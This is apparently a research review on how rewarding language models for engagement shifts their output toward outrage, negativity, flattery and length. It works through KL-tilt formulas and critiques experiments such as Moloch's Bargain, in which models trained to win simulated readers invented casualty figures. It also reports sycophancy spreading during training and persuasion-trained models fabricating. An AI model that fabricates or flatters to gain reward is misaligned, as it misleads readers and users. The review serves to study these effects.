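Gauthier and colleagues didn't measure outrage in posts or whether participants wrote more of it, so their experiment doesn't directly test either loop. Their data do offer some evidence on how much replies matter. Posts averaged 13,212 likes and 722 comments in the algorithmic feed (55 comments per 1,000 likes), compared with 2,781 likes and 145 comments in the chronological feed (52 per 1,000). The algorithm evidently promoted popular posts, but not posts with unusually many comments relative to likes. This is only weak evidence against Epstein's explanation, because the algorithm's ranking depends partly on how likely a particular user is to reply, and a post can provoke that user without provoking most people.

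Offline events, more than likes or ranking, seem to be the main reason that hostility rises and falls over a year. *The event-driven nature of online political hostility* (Rasmussen and Petersen, 2023) found that offline events drove every major shift in political hostility on Twitter during the 2020 US election year. Their effects were larger in the most hostile and politically uniform networks, where copying of norms would be strongest. Personality also matters. *Social media users experience more political hostility*, a survey across countries, found that the same status-driven people are hostile online and face to face, although it relied on self-reports.

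### How closely a person resembles a rewarded model

Lindström and colleagues modelled human posting with a policy gradient method, the kind usually used to train language models on reward. In both cases, a result above a reference level makes the preceding behaviour more likely. A person or a model can therefore drift toward outrage without intending to or understanding why it gets a better response.

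However, likes and training rewards are judged against different baselines. A person compares today's likes with what they usually get, so the push toward outrage fades once they are used to the extra likes. They also publish only one version of a post, so they never find out how many likes a calm version would have received. Model training often compares drafts for the same prompt with each other, so an outraged draft that outscores the calm ones is above average every time. The push toward outrage therefore continues until the model has almost stopped writing calm drafts for that prompt.

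Habit in people and a KL penalty in models both slow learning. Turner's habit term keeps people close to their recent behaviour, so a person who slowly becomes angrier forms an angry habit, which then helps to keep them angry. A KL penalty, by contrast, keeps pulling the model back toward its starting point however long training lasts.

Norms probably also affect people and models differently. People see others' posts every day and adjust to them. During reward training, a model receives such posts only if developers include them in its prompts, so an angry feed affects it mainly through the reward and any human posts in its earlier training text.

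The human studies therefore suggest that rewarding a model for engagement would make it express more outrage, but not how much more. The 2% to 3% increase for doubled feedback was measured in people whose jobs, friends and opinions also influenced what they tweeted, and most of them had been tweeting for a long time. A model's developers choose its learning rate and the number of drafts that are scored, so the effect could be a different size.

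## From a sharing statistic to a prediction about a generator

Studies of human posts have found, for example, 12% more shares for each additional moral-emotional word. To predict how many of these words a rewarded model will write, we also need to know how the model wrote before training and how strongly its developers optimize for reward. A short formula combines these three inputs. It assumes training has reached its ideal end point, which real training only approaches, so it predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

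### How a KL penalty shapes the trained model

Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the starting model writes text y in response to prompt x, and π(y|x) the same probability after training. The whole set of these probabilities is the model's policy. With a KL penalty, developers maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π₀), where KL(π, π₀) = E[log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]

and both averages run over the texts that the trained model writes. A model that writes exactly as before pays nothing, because every ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A model that has become ten times as likely to write each of the texts it now produces pays 2.3β. A small β makes it cheap to move away from the starting policy, so the reward has more influence.

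The penalty also keeps the output varied. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without it the best policy is to write only the highest-scoring text, every time. This would happen even if the reward captured perfectly what people want. With the penalty, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each text starts with its old probability, which training multiplies by a factor that grows exponentially with the text's score. This is called an exponential tilt. If one text scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

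*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a proof that takes only a few lines. Rearranging the formula for π* gives r = β log Z + β log(π*/π₀). Substituting this for r in the objective leaves

β log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

Training can't change the first term. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π = π*. The proof doesn't depend on the source of the reward, so the formula holds for predicted clicks or shares. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same formula to rewards from human preferences and automatic checks of correctness.

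In practice, β is only one limit on how far a model moves. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. Meta used both methods when training its advertisement writer. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* reports that the reward kept rising during training, but after a while the text became irrelevant or repetitive. Meta therefore chose an earlier version, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small round of human ratings. In the examples below, β is best read as a measure of the overall pressure toward reward, with smaller values meaning more pressure.

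### The covariance rule

Let g be the amount of some feature in a text, such as the number of moral-emotional words. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that the tilt changes the average of g for a given prompt by exactly

Cov₀(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

Cov₀ is the covariance across the starting model's own drafts. It is positive if drafts with more of the feature tend to have a larger exp(r/β). When pressure is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is approximately

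Cov₀(g, r) / β

For a feature that a text either has or lacks, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward, where p is the share of drafts with the feature. Suppose 20% of drafts are angry and the angry ones earn 0.1 more reward on average. At β = 1, the predicted change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016, so the angry share rises from 20% to 21.6%. If only 1% of drafts were angry, the same gap would add about 0.1 percentage points.

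The covariance is across drafts for the same prompt, so the subject is usually fixed. When live readers supply the reward, the generator therefore can't gain from the part of the retweet correlation that comes from subject matter. A generator that picks its own subjects can gain from that part too, and its text may become angrier just because it chooses subjects that provoke more anger.

A feature can also spread without earning any reward. If a model's angry drafts tend to be its most vivid, and readers click on vivid writing, rewarding clicks will make its writing angrier as well as more vivid. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, compare this with foxes that a Soviet geneticist bred only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails.

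Soubki and colleagues use the Price equation, a rule from evolutionary biology. Under this rule, the change in the average of a feature of the text itself after a training step equals the feature's covariance with the factor by which the step multiplied each text's probability. This is true of any update, with or without a KL penalty. They tested their estimates on a language model with half a billion parameters, rewarding it for correct answers to four-option arithmetic questions. The prompts included a hint from a user, and the researchers varied how often the hint was right.

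| Hints correct during training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 25% (no better than guessing) | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |

The reward never depended on agreeing with the user, but agreement spread in some runs where it tended to coincide with correct answers. The Price estimates, averaged over the three runs, ended within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition. However, they use the probabilities after each step, so they account for a change that has already happened and don't forecast the next one. Runs with equally accurate hints also ended very differently. A model that follows every hint is right only as often as the hints are, while a model trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. Some runs therefore ended with a strategy much worse than the best one, which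 the formula for π* would not predict.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the same problem by introducing a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### When averages mislead

The weak-pressure rule depends on average reward, but strong pressure gives much more weight to the few texts with the highest scores. Suppose every calm draft scores 1, while angry drafts score 0 nine times out of ten and 5 the rest of the time. Angry drafts average only 0.5, so weak pressure should make them rarer. If 10% of the starting drafts are angry, the exact formula gives an angry share of 9.6% under weak pressure (β = 5) but 39% under stronger pressure (β = 1).

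This matters for shares because a few posts get most of them. If angry posts usually fail but occasionally do extremely well, an average effect from a regression could even have the wrong sign for a generator under strong pressure to get shares. A reward model that predicts average shares would remove much of this effect, since it couldn't identify beforehand which angry posts will go viral.

Some developers generate several drafts and keep the one with the highest score, instead of relying on a KL penalty alone. Shapira and colleagues show that this follows a similar rule, except that the draft's rank matters instead of its exact score. Suppose 10% of drafts are angry and an angry draft always scores higher than a calm one. The best of four drafts will be angry if any of the four is, which happens 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of the time. If the model learns to write like the selected drafts and the developers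 repeat the process, 81% of the drafts selected in the second round will be angry.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the gap in average reward predicts the direction of change. For questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring response from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others. This supports the rule, but the test was fairly easy to pass because the highest-scoring response will usually be of the kind that scores higher on average. The test also did not involve retraining a model.

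### From 12% more shares to a word count

Suppose a reward model scores each post by the logarithm of the shares it expects. If each moral-emotional word multiplies expected shares by 1.12, it adds ln 1.12 = 0.113 to the reward. Suppose too that the starting model averages one such word per post, that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, and that everything else affecting the reward is independent of the count. The starting probability of k words is then

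P₀(k) = e⁻¹ / k!

The tilt multiplies this by exp(0.113k/β), or cᵏ with c = exp(0.113/β). The new probabilities are proportional to cᵏ/k!, which gives another Poisson distribution, with mean c. The trained model therefore averages c moral-emotional words per post.

| | Average words per post | Average from the weak-pressure rule | Posts with five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1 | 0.4% |
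| β = 1 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 0.6% |
| β = 0.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 20% |
| β = 0.05 | 9.6 | 3.3 | 96% |

At β = 1, the sharing statistic carries over almost unchanged: 12% more shares per word leads to 12% more words, and the weak-pressure rule is accurate. At β = 0.1, the same advantage triples the word count, and the rule's estimate is much too low.

Strong pressure also magnifies any error in the original statistic. The 95% interval for the pooled estimate runs from 1.06 to 1.19, which gives an average of 1.8 to 5.7 words at β = 0.1 and 3.2 to 32 at β = 0.05. If live readers supply the reward and only half of the 0.113 is a causal effect of the wording, the average at β = 0.1 is 1.8 words instead of 3.1.

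The figure of 9.6 words is not believable. Researchers measured the 12% increase per word mostly on posts with few moral-emotional words, and there is no evidence that the tenth word adds as much as the first. Ten such words would also leave little room in a short post for facts or jokes, so the rest of the reward would no longer be independent of the number of moral-emotional words. Readers would probably also tire of such posts, as Upworthy's readers seem to have tired of its headlines.

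A reward model fitted to old data would not reflect that fatigue. Meta's ad-writing model, for example, was trained on a single round of past results, with no feedback on how people responded to its own text. So a forecast of what a generator will write can be right even when the forecast of its shares is wrong. But a reward model is unlikely to add exactly 0.113 for every word without limit, so even the forecast of the text is unreliable this far from the data.

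The same method works for headlines. In the Upworthy tests, a headline with a negative-emotion word beat an otherwise identical one about 54.5% of the time. A reward model trained on such pairs would give the negative headline a score ln(0.545/0.455) = 0.18 points higher. The tilt multiplies the odds that a headline contains such a word by exp(0.18/β). If 30% of the starting model's headlines contain one, the share rises to 34% at β = 1 and 72% at β = 0.1.

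### Conditions for transfer

A statistic linking a feature of human posts to sharing is a good guide to what a generator will write only if four conditions hold. The starting model must sometimes produce the feature, the reward must count the response the feature provokes, the rest of training must not cancel the feature's advantage, and any reward model used must have learned to score the feature.

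Training can't reinforce a draft that never appears. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait that no output had could neither rise nor fall. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes reward training as amplifying behaviours learned in pretraining. Suppose a model writes a dangerous dare once in a million drafts. Developers who score eight drafts for each of 10,000 prompts have about an 8% chance of seeing at least one. In theory, the dare could still grow to half of the output if it scored about 14β points more than everything else, but real training would probably never find it. A dare is much more likely to appear when the prompt asks for a challenge. Long training can also reach features that were very rare at first, because each small change in the model makes slightly different drafts common enough to be sampled and scored.

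Rewarding engagement also can't make a feature much more common if nearly every draft already has it. For example, a model that already ends every post with a question can't do so more often, however many comments questions attract.

The prediction depends on which signal is rewarded. The rage bait on Japanese X, for example, drew extra replies but hardly any extra likes. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of a Meta chatbot's messages would get a heart. Users gave hearts to about one message in 1,000, typically for encouragement, for answers that seemed correct, or at the end of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The covariance rule therefore predicts that this reward will produce more warmth and more goodbyes, and gives no reason to expect more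 outrage.

Return visits are a harder signal to learn from. Han and colleagues warn that signals that are very long-term or unrelated to particular responses can be much more difficult to model. Developers may therefore use a quicker signal instead. In Meta's data, users whose first-day share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and satisfied users may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

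Another term in the reward can cancel the advantage. Both Soubki and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any text with an unwanted feature. Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest penalty that stops the feature from becoming more common:

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among the starting model's drafts with the feature, and m₀ is the same average among those without it. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed. In the headline example, where a negative word always adds 0.18 points, the penalty is 0.18.

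A penalty like this works only as well as the software that detects the feature. Penalising a list of angry words would not affect rage bait that contains none of them, and could make it more common by removing its competition. General safety training may not help much either. Han and colleagues found that their heart-based reward sometimes penalised the chatbot for refusing requests it should refuse, and they relied on a separate safety reward to offset this. But they applied the safety reward only to prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, so it would not directly restrain a habit that appeared in ordinary conversation.

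A reward model's training data must also include comparisons between texts with and without the feature. Shapira and colleagues show that only these comparisons can create a gap between the average scores of the two groups. Meta trained the reward model for its advertisement writer on about 7 million pairs of human-written advertisements that were identical except for the main text, so differences in image or target audience can't explain the differences in clicks. But presumably few advertisers test an insulting version of their own advertisement, so the model would have had little data on whether insults attract clicks.

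Angry posts can win most comparisons with calm ones and still get a lower average reward. Suppose they have a 60% chance of beating calm posts in 90% of pairings and a 1% chance in the other 10%. Their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so a reward model that fits these results exactly gives angry posts a slightly lower average score, and under weak optimization pressure the generator would become calmer.

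A reward model trained on platform logs may favour angry words because they tend to accompany popular subjects, not because they increase engagement. It may also fail to learn something that matters to readers. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from nonfactual ones, so it would have done little to make the chatbot accurate.

Developers can also remove an unwanted correlation before training. Han and colleagues made sure their reward model's scores had little correlation with length, and the chatbot's responses then barely changed in length.

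### Predictions for each feature and reward

The table below assumes the four conditions hold. A strong prediction is supported by experiments on wording or by similar correlations in several independent datasets. A weak prediction rests on evidence that is indirect, conflicting or from a single source. "Absent" means there is no good reason to expect an increase, and in some cases the feature may become less common. The ratings cover only the direction of change. Negative words, for example, have a well-supported but small effect on clicks.

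"Reactions" covers likes on public posts and hearts and thumbs-up in private chats. Most predictions about return visits are missing because studies of posts and headlines record the response to one message, not whether the reader comes back. The strong prediction for outrage and comments is based only on correlations, so it is more likely to hold for a reward model trained on platform logs than for live readers.

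| Feature | Clicks | Shares | Comments | Reactions | Return visits | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak | Absent | Pooled data and experiments on intentions support shares, and data from three countries support comments. Results for clicks and likes conflict. |
| Out-group hostility | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak | Absent | Words about the other side go with many more shares, and politicians' attacks get more engagement. The headline tests covered group identity, not hostility itself. |
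| Negativity | Strong | Weak | Weak | Absent | Absent | Randomized tests support clicks. The link with shares depends on the topic, condemnation and suffering have opposite links with comments, and hearts go to positive messages. |
| Curiosity gap | Weak | Absent | Absent | Weak | Absent | Withholding more information raises clicks only up to a point. Evidence on likes conflicts, and people say they are less willing to share clickbait. |
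| Engagement bait | Absent | Weak | Weak | Weak | Absent | A request names the action that earns the reward, but there is little evidence on how often people comply. |
| Length | Weak | Weak | Absent | Absent | Absent | Longer headlines did slightly better at Upworthy but not in every study. Length may also explain why counts of arbitrary letters predicted retweets. |
| Dares | Weak | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Videos of "dangerous" challenges got more views, but no more responses per view. Text can't supply the demonstration, and the reward doesn't count imitation. |
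| Flattery | Absent | Absent | Absent | Strong | Weak | Hearts go to warm messages, and reward models often score agreement above correction. Evidence on return visits conflicts, since an honesty prompt also raised them. |

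## Experiments with generators of posts, headlines and advertisements

Few researchers have tested these predictions by rewarding a generator of public text for engagement, and the best-known experiment used simulated readers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to appeal to simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. The title refers to competitive success gained by sacrificing honesty or safety. In their summary, they report that a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

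All three figures describe the same model, and the increases start from very low rates. The other model became less likely to spread disinformation, as the study defines it.

### Choosing between two posts

The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters. For the social media task, El and Zou gave them news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and instructed them to write a post that would get the most likes while staying faithful to the facts. A model wrote two posts about each article. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 readers, who each wrote down what they thought of the two posts and chose the one they would like. El and Zou used 1,024 articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

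GPT-4o-mini simulated the 20 readers from short character descriptions, and the readers were not meant to resemble the users of any platform. El and Zou print two of the descriptions, one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and one of an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou tried two ways of training a model on these choices. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing post and trains the model to imitate the one most readers chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each reader thought. Neither method uses a KL penalty or a separate reward model, so this is a simple case of keeping the best draft.

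The table shows the results for social media posts. The first row is the share of comparisons a model won against its untrained version, so 50% means no improvement.

| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won | 50% | 55.4% | 57.5% | 50% | 52.8% | 52.4% |
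| "Disinformation" | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The "7.5% engagement boost" is Qwen's 57.5% win rate minus 50%. It doesn't mean the posts would get 7.5% more likes in a feed, where they would compete with everything else on the screen.

### What the probes counted

El and Zou measured harmful content by asking GPT-4o a set of questions, called probes, about each post. The disinformation probe asked whether the post introduced any numbers or quantitative claims that the source did not contain. For example, an article reported that a bombing in Quetta had killed at least 78 people, and a post written after text feedback put the number at 80. The probe would catch that error but miss an invented quotation, and it would wrongly flag a true statistic that the article left out.

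Out of 1,024 test posts, Qwen's rates correspond to about 17 posts with added numbers before training and 49 after text feedback, and Llama's to about 80 before and 57 after. Chance alone would typically shift the before-and-after difference by about 8 posts for Qwen and 12 for Llama, so Qwen's increase is clear and Llama's decrease is borderline.

The results for unsafe encouragement are much weaker. This probe tested whether a post encouraged or glamorised unsafe, harmful or illegal acts, including dangerous stunts. Qwen's 16.3% increase is a rise from about 16 posts to 19, and Llama's count rose from 10 to 14. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The probe also missed four of the ten posts that human annotators considered harmful, so the true rates may be higher both before and after training.

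El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training again made the models more successful, but unsafe encouragement and disinformation each fell in three of the four combinations of model and training method. Disinformation rose only for Qwen with text feedback.

Even that increase was smaller in the second experiment. Untrained Qwen's rate of disinformation was 1.66% in the first experiment and 2.70% in the second, although an untrained model has had no contact with the readers and its rate shouldn't depend on who they are. After text feedback, the rate was 4.79% in both experiments, so the increases of 189% with the first audience and 77% with the second differ only because the starting rates did.

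The size of the increase is another reason to doubt that readers' preferences fully explain it. If 1.66% of drafts contain an invented number, only about 3.3% of pairs will contain at least one such draft. Readers who always preferred invented numbers could therefore at most double their frequency among the winning posts. Qwen reached 3.97% after it was trained to imitate those winners. Either its starting rate was low by chance, or fine-tuning made it less faithful to its sources for reasons unrelated to what readers liked. Fine-tuning a third model on randomly chosen posts would help distinguish these explanations.

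Qwen's sales pitches raise the same doubt. After rejection fine-tuning, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, even though the model's win rate with simulated shoppers was almost unchanged, at 50.1%. The increase is about five pitches in 1,024, so it could be due to chance.

### Populist language in campaign statements

No probe measured moral outrage. The closest was a question about populist language in campaign statements, which gave "take back" and "the system is broken" as examples. The models wrote these statements from the biographies of real candidates for the US Congress, and the simulated voters chose between them.

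Populist language was already common before training and became more common after it. Qwen's rate rose from 26.7% to 30.0% with rejection fine-tuning and to 29.9% with text feedback. Llama's rose from 23.0% to 24.5% and 25.0%, respectively. With the second audience, the relative increases were larger, ranging from 14% to 25%. The rate rose in all eight combinations of model, method and audience, the most consistent result in the study.

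In El and Zou's example, the untrained model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, it said the candidate opposed "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". This is out-group hostility, but the probe would also count a promise to fight for the people, even if the promise attacked nobody in particular. The model was rewarded for votes rather than likes or shares, so the result supports the prediction about hostility only indirectly.

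Simulated voters may also be more partisan than real ones. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, had language models reply to political posts on X in the role of 1,186 real users. When the models saw examples of a user's past posts, their replies matched the user's politics better but became more extreme and more toxic than the user's own. When one model, DeepSeek, played users whose posts were politically neutral, its share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13% once it had seen examples.

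That kind of exaggeration is a less likely explanation for El and Zou's result, because populist language increased more with the second audience, whose descriptions contained no politics. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4o-mini favours certain kinds of writing whatever character it plays. El and Zou suggest that a simulated audience may favour writing that resembles its own style. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) reports that in simulated social networks some models always gathered engagement and others always failed to, which also suggests that simulated users respond to a model's style.

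El and Zou also tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini itself. OpenAI's system rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks. That safeguard would block the use with the clearest political risk, but it would not stop a developer from training a generator that learned to invent casualty figures.

### Whether real people agree with the simulation

El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one by the untrained Llama and one by Llama trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. Participants chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated shoppers had chosen it 55.9% of the time.

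The match is encouraging for simulated audiences, but the 925 choices are weaker evidence than 925 independent choices would be, because they came from only 38 people and 49 products. El and Zou's significance test treated every choice as independent. The close match could also be partly luck. There is no such comparison with people for social media posts. El and Zou acknowledge that readers who already know about a news event may notice a false number and dislike the post for it.

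*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a later paper, reports a similar problem with a different reward. Researchers rewarded two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, solely for changing what a listener believed. After this training, the models used misaligned strategies over 25% more often and produced more than four times as many fabrications per game. Persuasion differs from engagement, since a post can get thousands of angry comments without changing anyone's mind. But the result makes it more plausible that a reward with no term for accuracy encourages fabrication, and that El and Zou's finding for Qwen wasn't just an accident of their method.

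### Advertisements and real clicks

Meta trained AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisements, on clicks from Facebook users. AdLlama started from an earlier model that had learned by imitating rewritten advertisements. A larger language model wrote some of these rewrites, and people wrote the others by following instructions such as "make actionable" and "pose as a question". *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* describes a ten-week test in early 2024 that randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to one of the two models.

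Advertisers with AdLlama had a click rate of about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for those without it, or roughly two more clicks per 1,000 displays. This is a relative increase of 6.7%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%. Without adjustment for advertisers' past performance, the rates were 3.44% and 3.04%.

Better wording may not fully explain the higher click rate. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements. Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best, so having more to choose from could raise the click rate even if the average text were no better. Advertisers also decided which of the model's suggestions to use. This matters for the predictions because an advertiser who dislikes an insulting or misleading suggestion can reject it before the public sees it.

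The researchers didn't analyse how AdLlama's wording differed from the earlier model's, so we don't know whether it used more negative words, withheld more information or made more exaggerated claims. The only clue about style is the drift toward longer text that made a length penalty necessary. This fits the weak prediction that a reward for clicks makes text longer, but it doesn't prove that readers prefer long advertisements, because the reward model could have learned to overrate them.

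Clicks are also a proxy for what advertisers want. The researchers would have preferred to reward purchases, but these were too rare to give a reliable signal. A generator that drew clicks from curious people who never bought anything would still earn a high reward.

### A reward learned from Reddit votes

A discussion site is a better place to look for anger than advertising, because advertisers have good reasons to avoid it. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) built a reward model from about 400,000 Reddit comments in 14,000 communities. They counted a comment as successful if its score was at least 40% of that of the comment it answered. The model predicted from the conversation whether a reply would succeed, and it was right 70.8% of the time.

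Scott and Roberts used this reward, with a KL penalty, to train six models with no earlier alignment training. They trained one version of each on prompts from an ordinary chat dataset and another on Reddit conversations. The table shows toxicity scores, which cover insults, threats and attacks on identity (lower is better).

| | Falcon-1B | Falcon-7B | Llama-8B | Pythia-70M | Pythia-1B | Pythia-6.9B |
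|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.058 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.095 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| Trained on chat prompts | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.070 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
| Trained on Reddit conversations | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.093 | 0.028 | 0.037 | 0.057 |

On chat prompts, the reward made five of the six models less toxic. On Reddit conversations, the Falcon and Llama models became more toxic and the Pythia models became less toxic. All six had the same reward, so Reddit users' tastes can't fully explain this difference.

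The general decrease on chat prompts may reflect how Reddit scores work. Readers can vote a comment down as well as up, so an insult that some people like and others dislike may get a low score. A count of likes leaves out the people who were annoyed, and counting replies rewards the writer for annoying them. The decrease may also reflect Scott and Roberts's removal of explicit content before they trained the reward model. Toxicity is only a rough substitute for moral outrage, since a furious post about an injustice may contain no insult.

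Scott and Roberts then gave a second reward model the name of the community and the time of the comment. It predicted success more accurately, but training Falcon-1B with it gave worse results, and Falcon-1B's toxicity score on chat prompts rose to 0.100. They suggest that the extra information let the reward model rely on facts about Reddit instead of the reply itself. The reward model that best predicts engagement therefore may not produce the best-behaved generator.

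Votes from a crowd did not clearly encourage flattery either. With chat prompts, scores on a test of sycophancy fell substantially for both Falcon models, rose slightly for Llama and stayed near zero for the Pythia models. One reason may be that many people can vote on a Reddit reply, so flattering the person it answers does little to impress the other voters, whereas a private chatbot's only audience is its user.

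The effect on truthfulness was less favourable. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell for all six models trained on chat prompts. In Scott and Roberts's results, factuality rose for all three Pythia models trained on Reddit conversations, although they say it fell in every condition.

Fine-tuning on social media text can reduce truthfulness even without a reward. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports similar declines in models fine-tuned on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and in models fine-tuned on a Reddit dataset of the same size. Exposure to such text can't explain the decline in Scott and Roberts's chat-prompt versions, whose reward training included no Reddit text. The reward may have favoured popular misconceptions, or the training process may have damaged truthfulness in some other way. Scores on a general knowledge test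 barely changed, which makes widespread forgetting unlikely. Training on an unrelated reward would be a stronger test of whether the process itself caused the decline.

Some developers reward a generator for resembling posts that have already succeeded. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, describe Walter, a prototype that learns from posts on Bluesky. Software multiplies a draft's similarity to each past post by that post's success, and the highest result becomes the reward. Krishnan and Evans measure success by subtracting the writer's usual engagement and comparing posts about the same article. This removes some of the advantage of famous writers and popular subjects, but a draft is still rewarded for sharing features that had nothing to do with a post's success. They left a full evaluation for later, so Walter doesn't yet show how such a reward affects tone.

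### Posts that people write with AI

Many people already use language models to write public posts, usually general-purpose models that are not known to have been trained on those posts' engagement. In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) analysed 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026. A detection model scored each post from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited it. The average was 0.50, but posts from before ChatGPT averaged 0.39, so the score is a noisy measure.

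Wu and colleagues compared posts by the same author, which rules out the possibility that popular people simply use AI more. A post that scored 0.1 higher than the author's others got 1.5% more reactions and 1.9% more comments. They then estimated how much of the link with total engagement ran through ten features of the posts:

| Feature | Share of the association with engagement |
|---|---|
| Greater length | 59.9% |
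| Fewer links | 34.0% |
| Requests for engagement | 4.8% |
| Bullet points, emoji and hashtags | −3.2% |
| Sentiment | −3.1% |
| Not explained by these features | 7.6% |

A post twice as long as the same author's others got 24% more engagement, and a post with a link got 17% less. Length and links were not randomly assigned, so these differences may not reflect how readers respond to them. People may write more when they have something interesting to say, and platforms may show posts with links to fewer people.

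Engagement bait explains little of the average gain because it is rare. Only 3.1% of posts asked readers to comment, but those posts got far more comments. The estimate implies that a post that would otherwise have got 5 comments, the median, would get between 8 and 9 if it included such a request. Some of these posts offer something in return. In one, the author promises to send a guide to making money on LinkedIn to anyone who comments "TRUST". Ending with a question, a subtler way to invite replies, was associated with slightly fewer comments.

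AI-assisted posts contained more explicit requests for engagement than the same authors' other posts. The difference between heavy and light AI users was larger. Among the fifth of authors with the highest AI scores, 3.4% of posts asked for comments, 5.6% asked for shares and 2.1% asked for follows. Among the fifth with the lowest scores, the figures were 1.0%, 2.2% and 0.6%. A model may add these requests by default, or people who want an audience may both use AI and ask for engagement.

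There was no sign of a turn toward political anger. Politics was the subject of 1.6% of heavy users' posts and 5.9% of light users'. Posts that were more positive also got more engagement. But employers and colleagues read LinkedIn posts, so people who post there have unusually strong reasons to stay calm. The human author also decides what to publish. A generator that posted automatically on an anonymous account would lack both restraints.

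Wu and colleagues had no data on shares, for which the prediction about outrage is strong. Their study is most useful as a description of how generators write before they are rewarded for engagement. If current models already write long posts and sometimes ask for comments, rewarding them for comments could reinforce both habits.

A model's public identity can also affect how people respond to its posts. Users of X can bring the chatbot Grok into a conversation by tagging its account. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) examined more than a million posts from such conversations. Grok's replies got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than human replies in the same threads. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that Grok's neutral tone and lack of a social identity discourage people from engaging. A more ordinary explanation is that someone who asks a factual question and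 gets an answer may have nothing to add. On LinkedIn, by contrast, AI-assisted posts usually weren't labeled as such.

### A network where every user is a model

On Chirper.ai, both the writers and the audience are language models. Each agent starts with a personality, remembers its past actions and decides whether to post, reply, like or follow. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) covers 7 million posts by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024, and reports that 31% of the agents had posted something toxic at least once.

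Those agents got slightly more engagement on average than the others, by 0.2 standard deviations, counting likes, views and comments together. This may be weak evidence that toxicity attracts engagement, because an agent that posts constantly has more chances both to attract attention and to write one toxic post.

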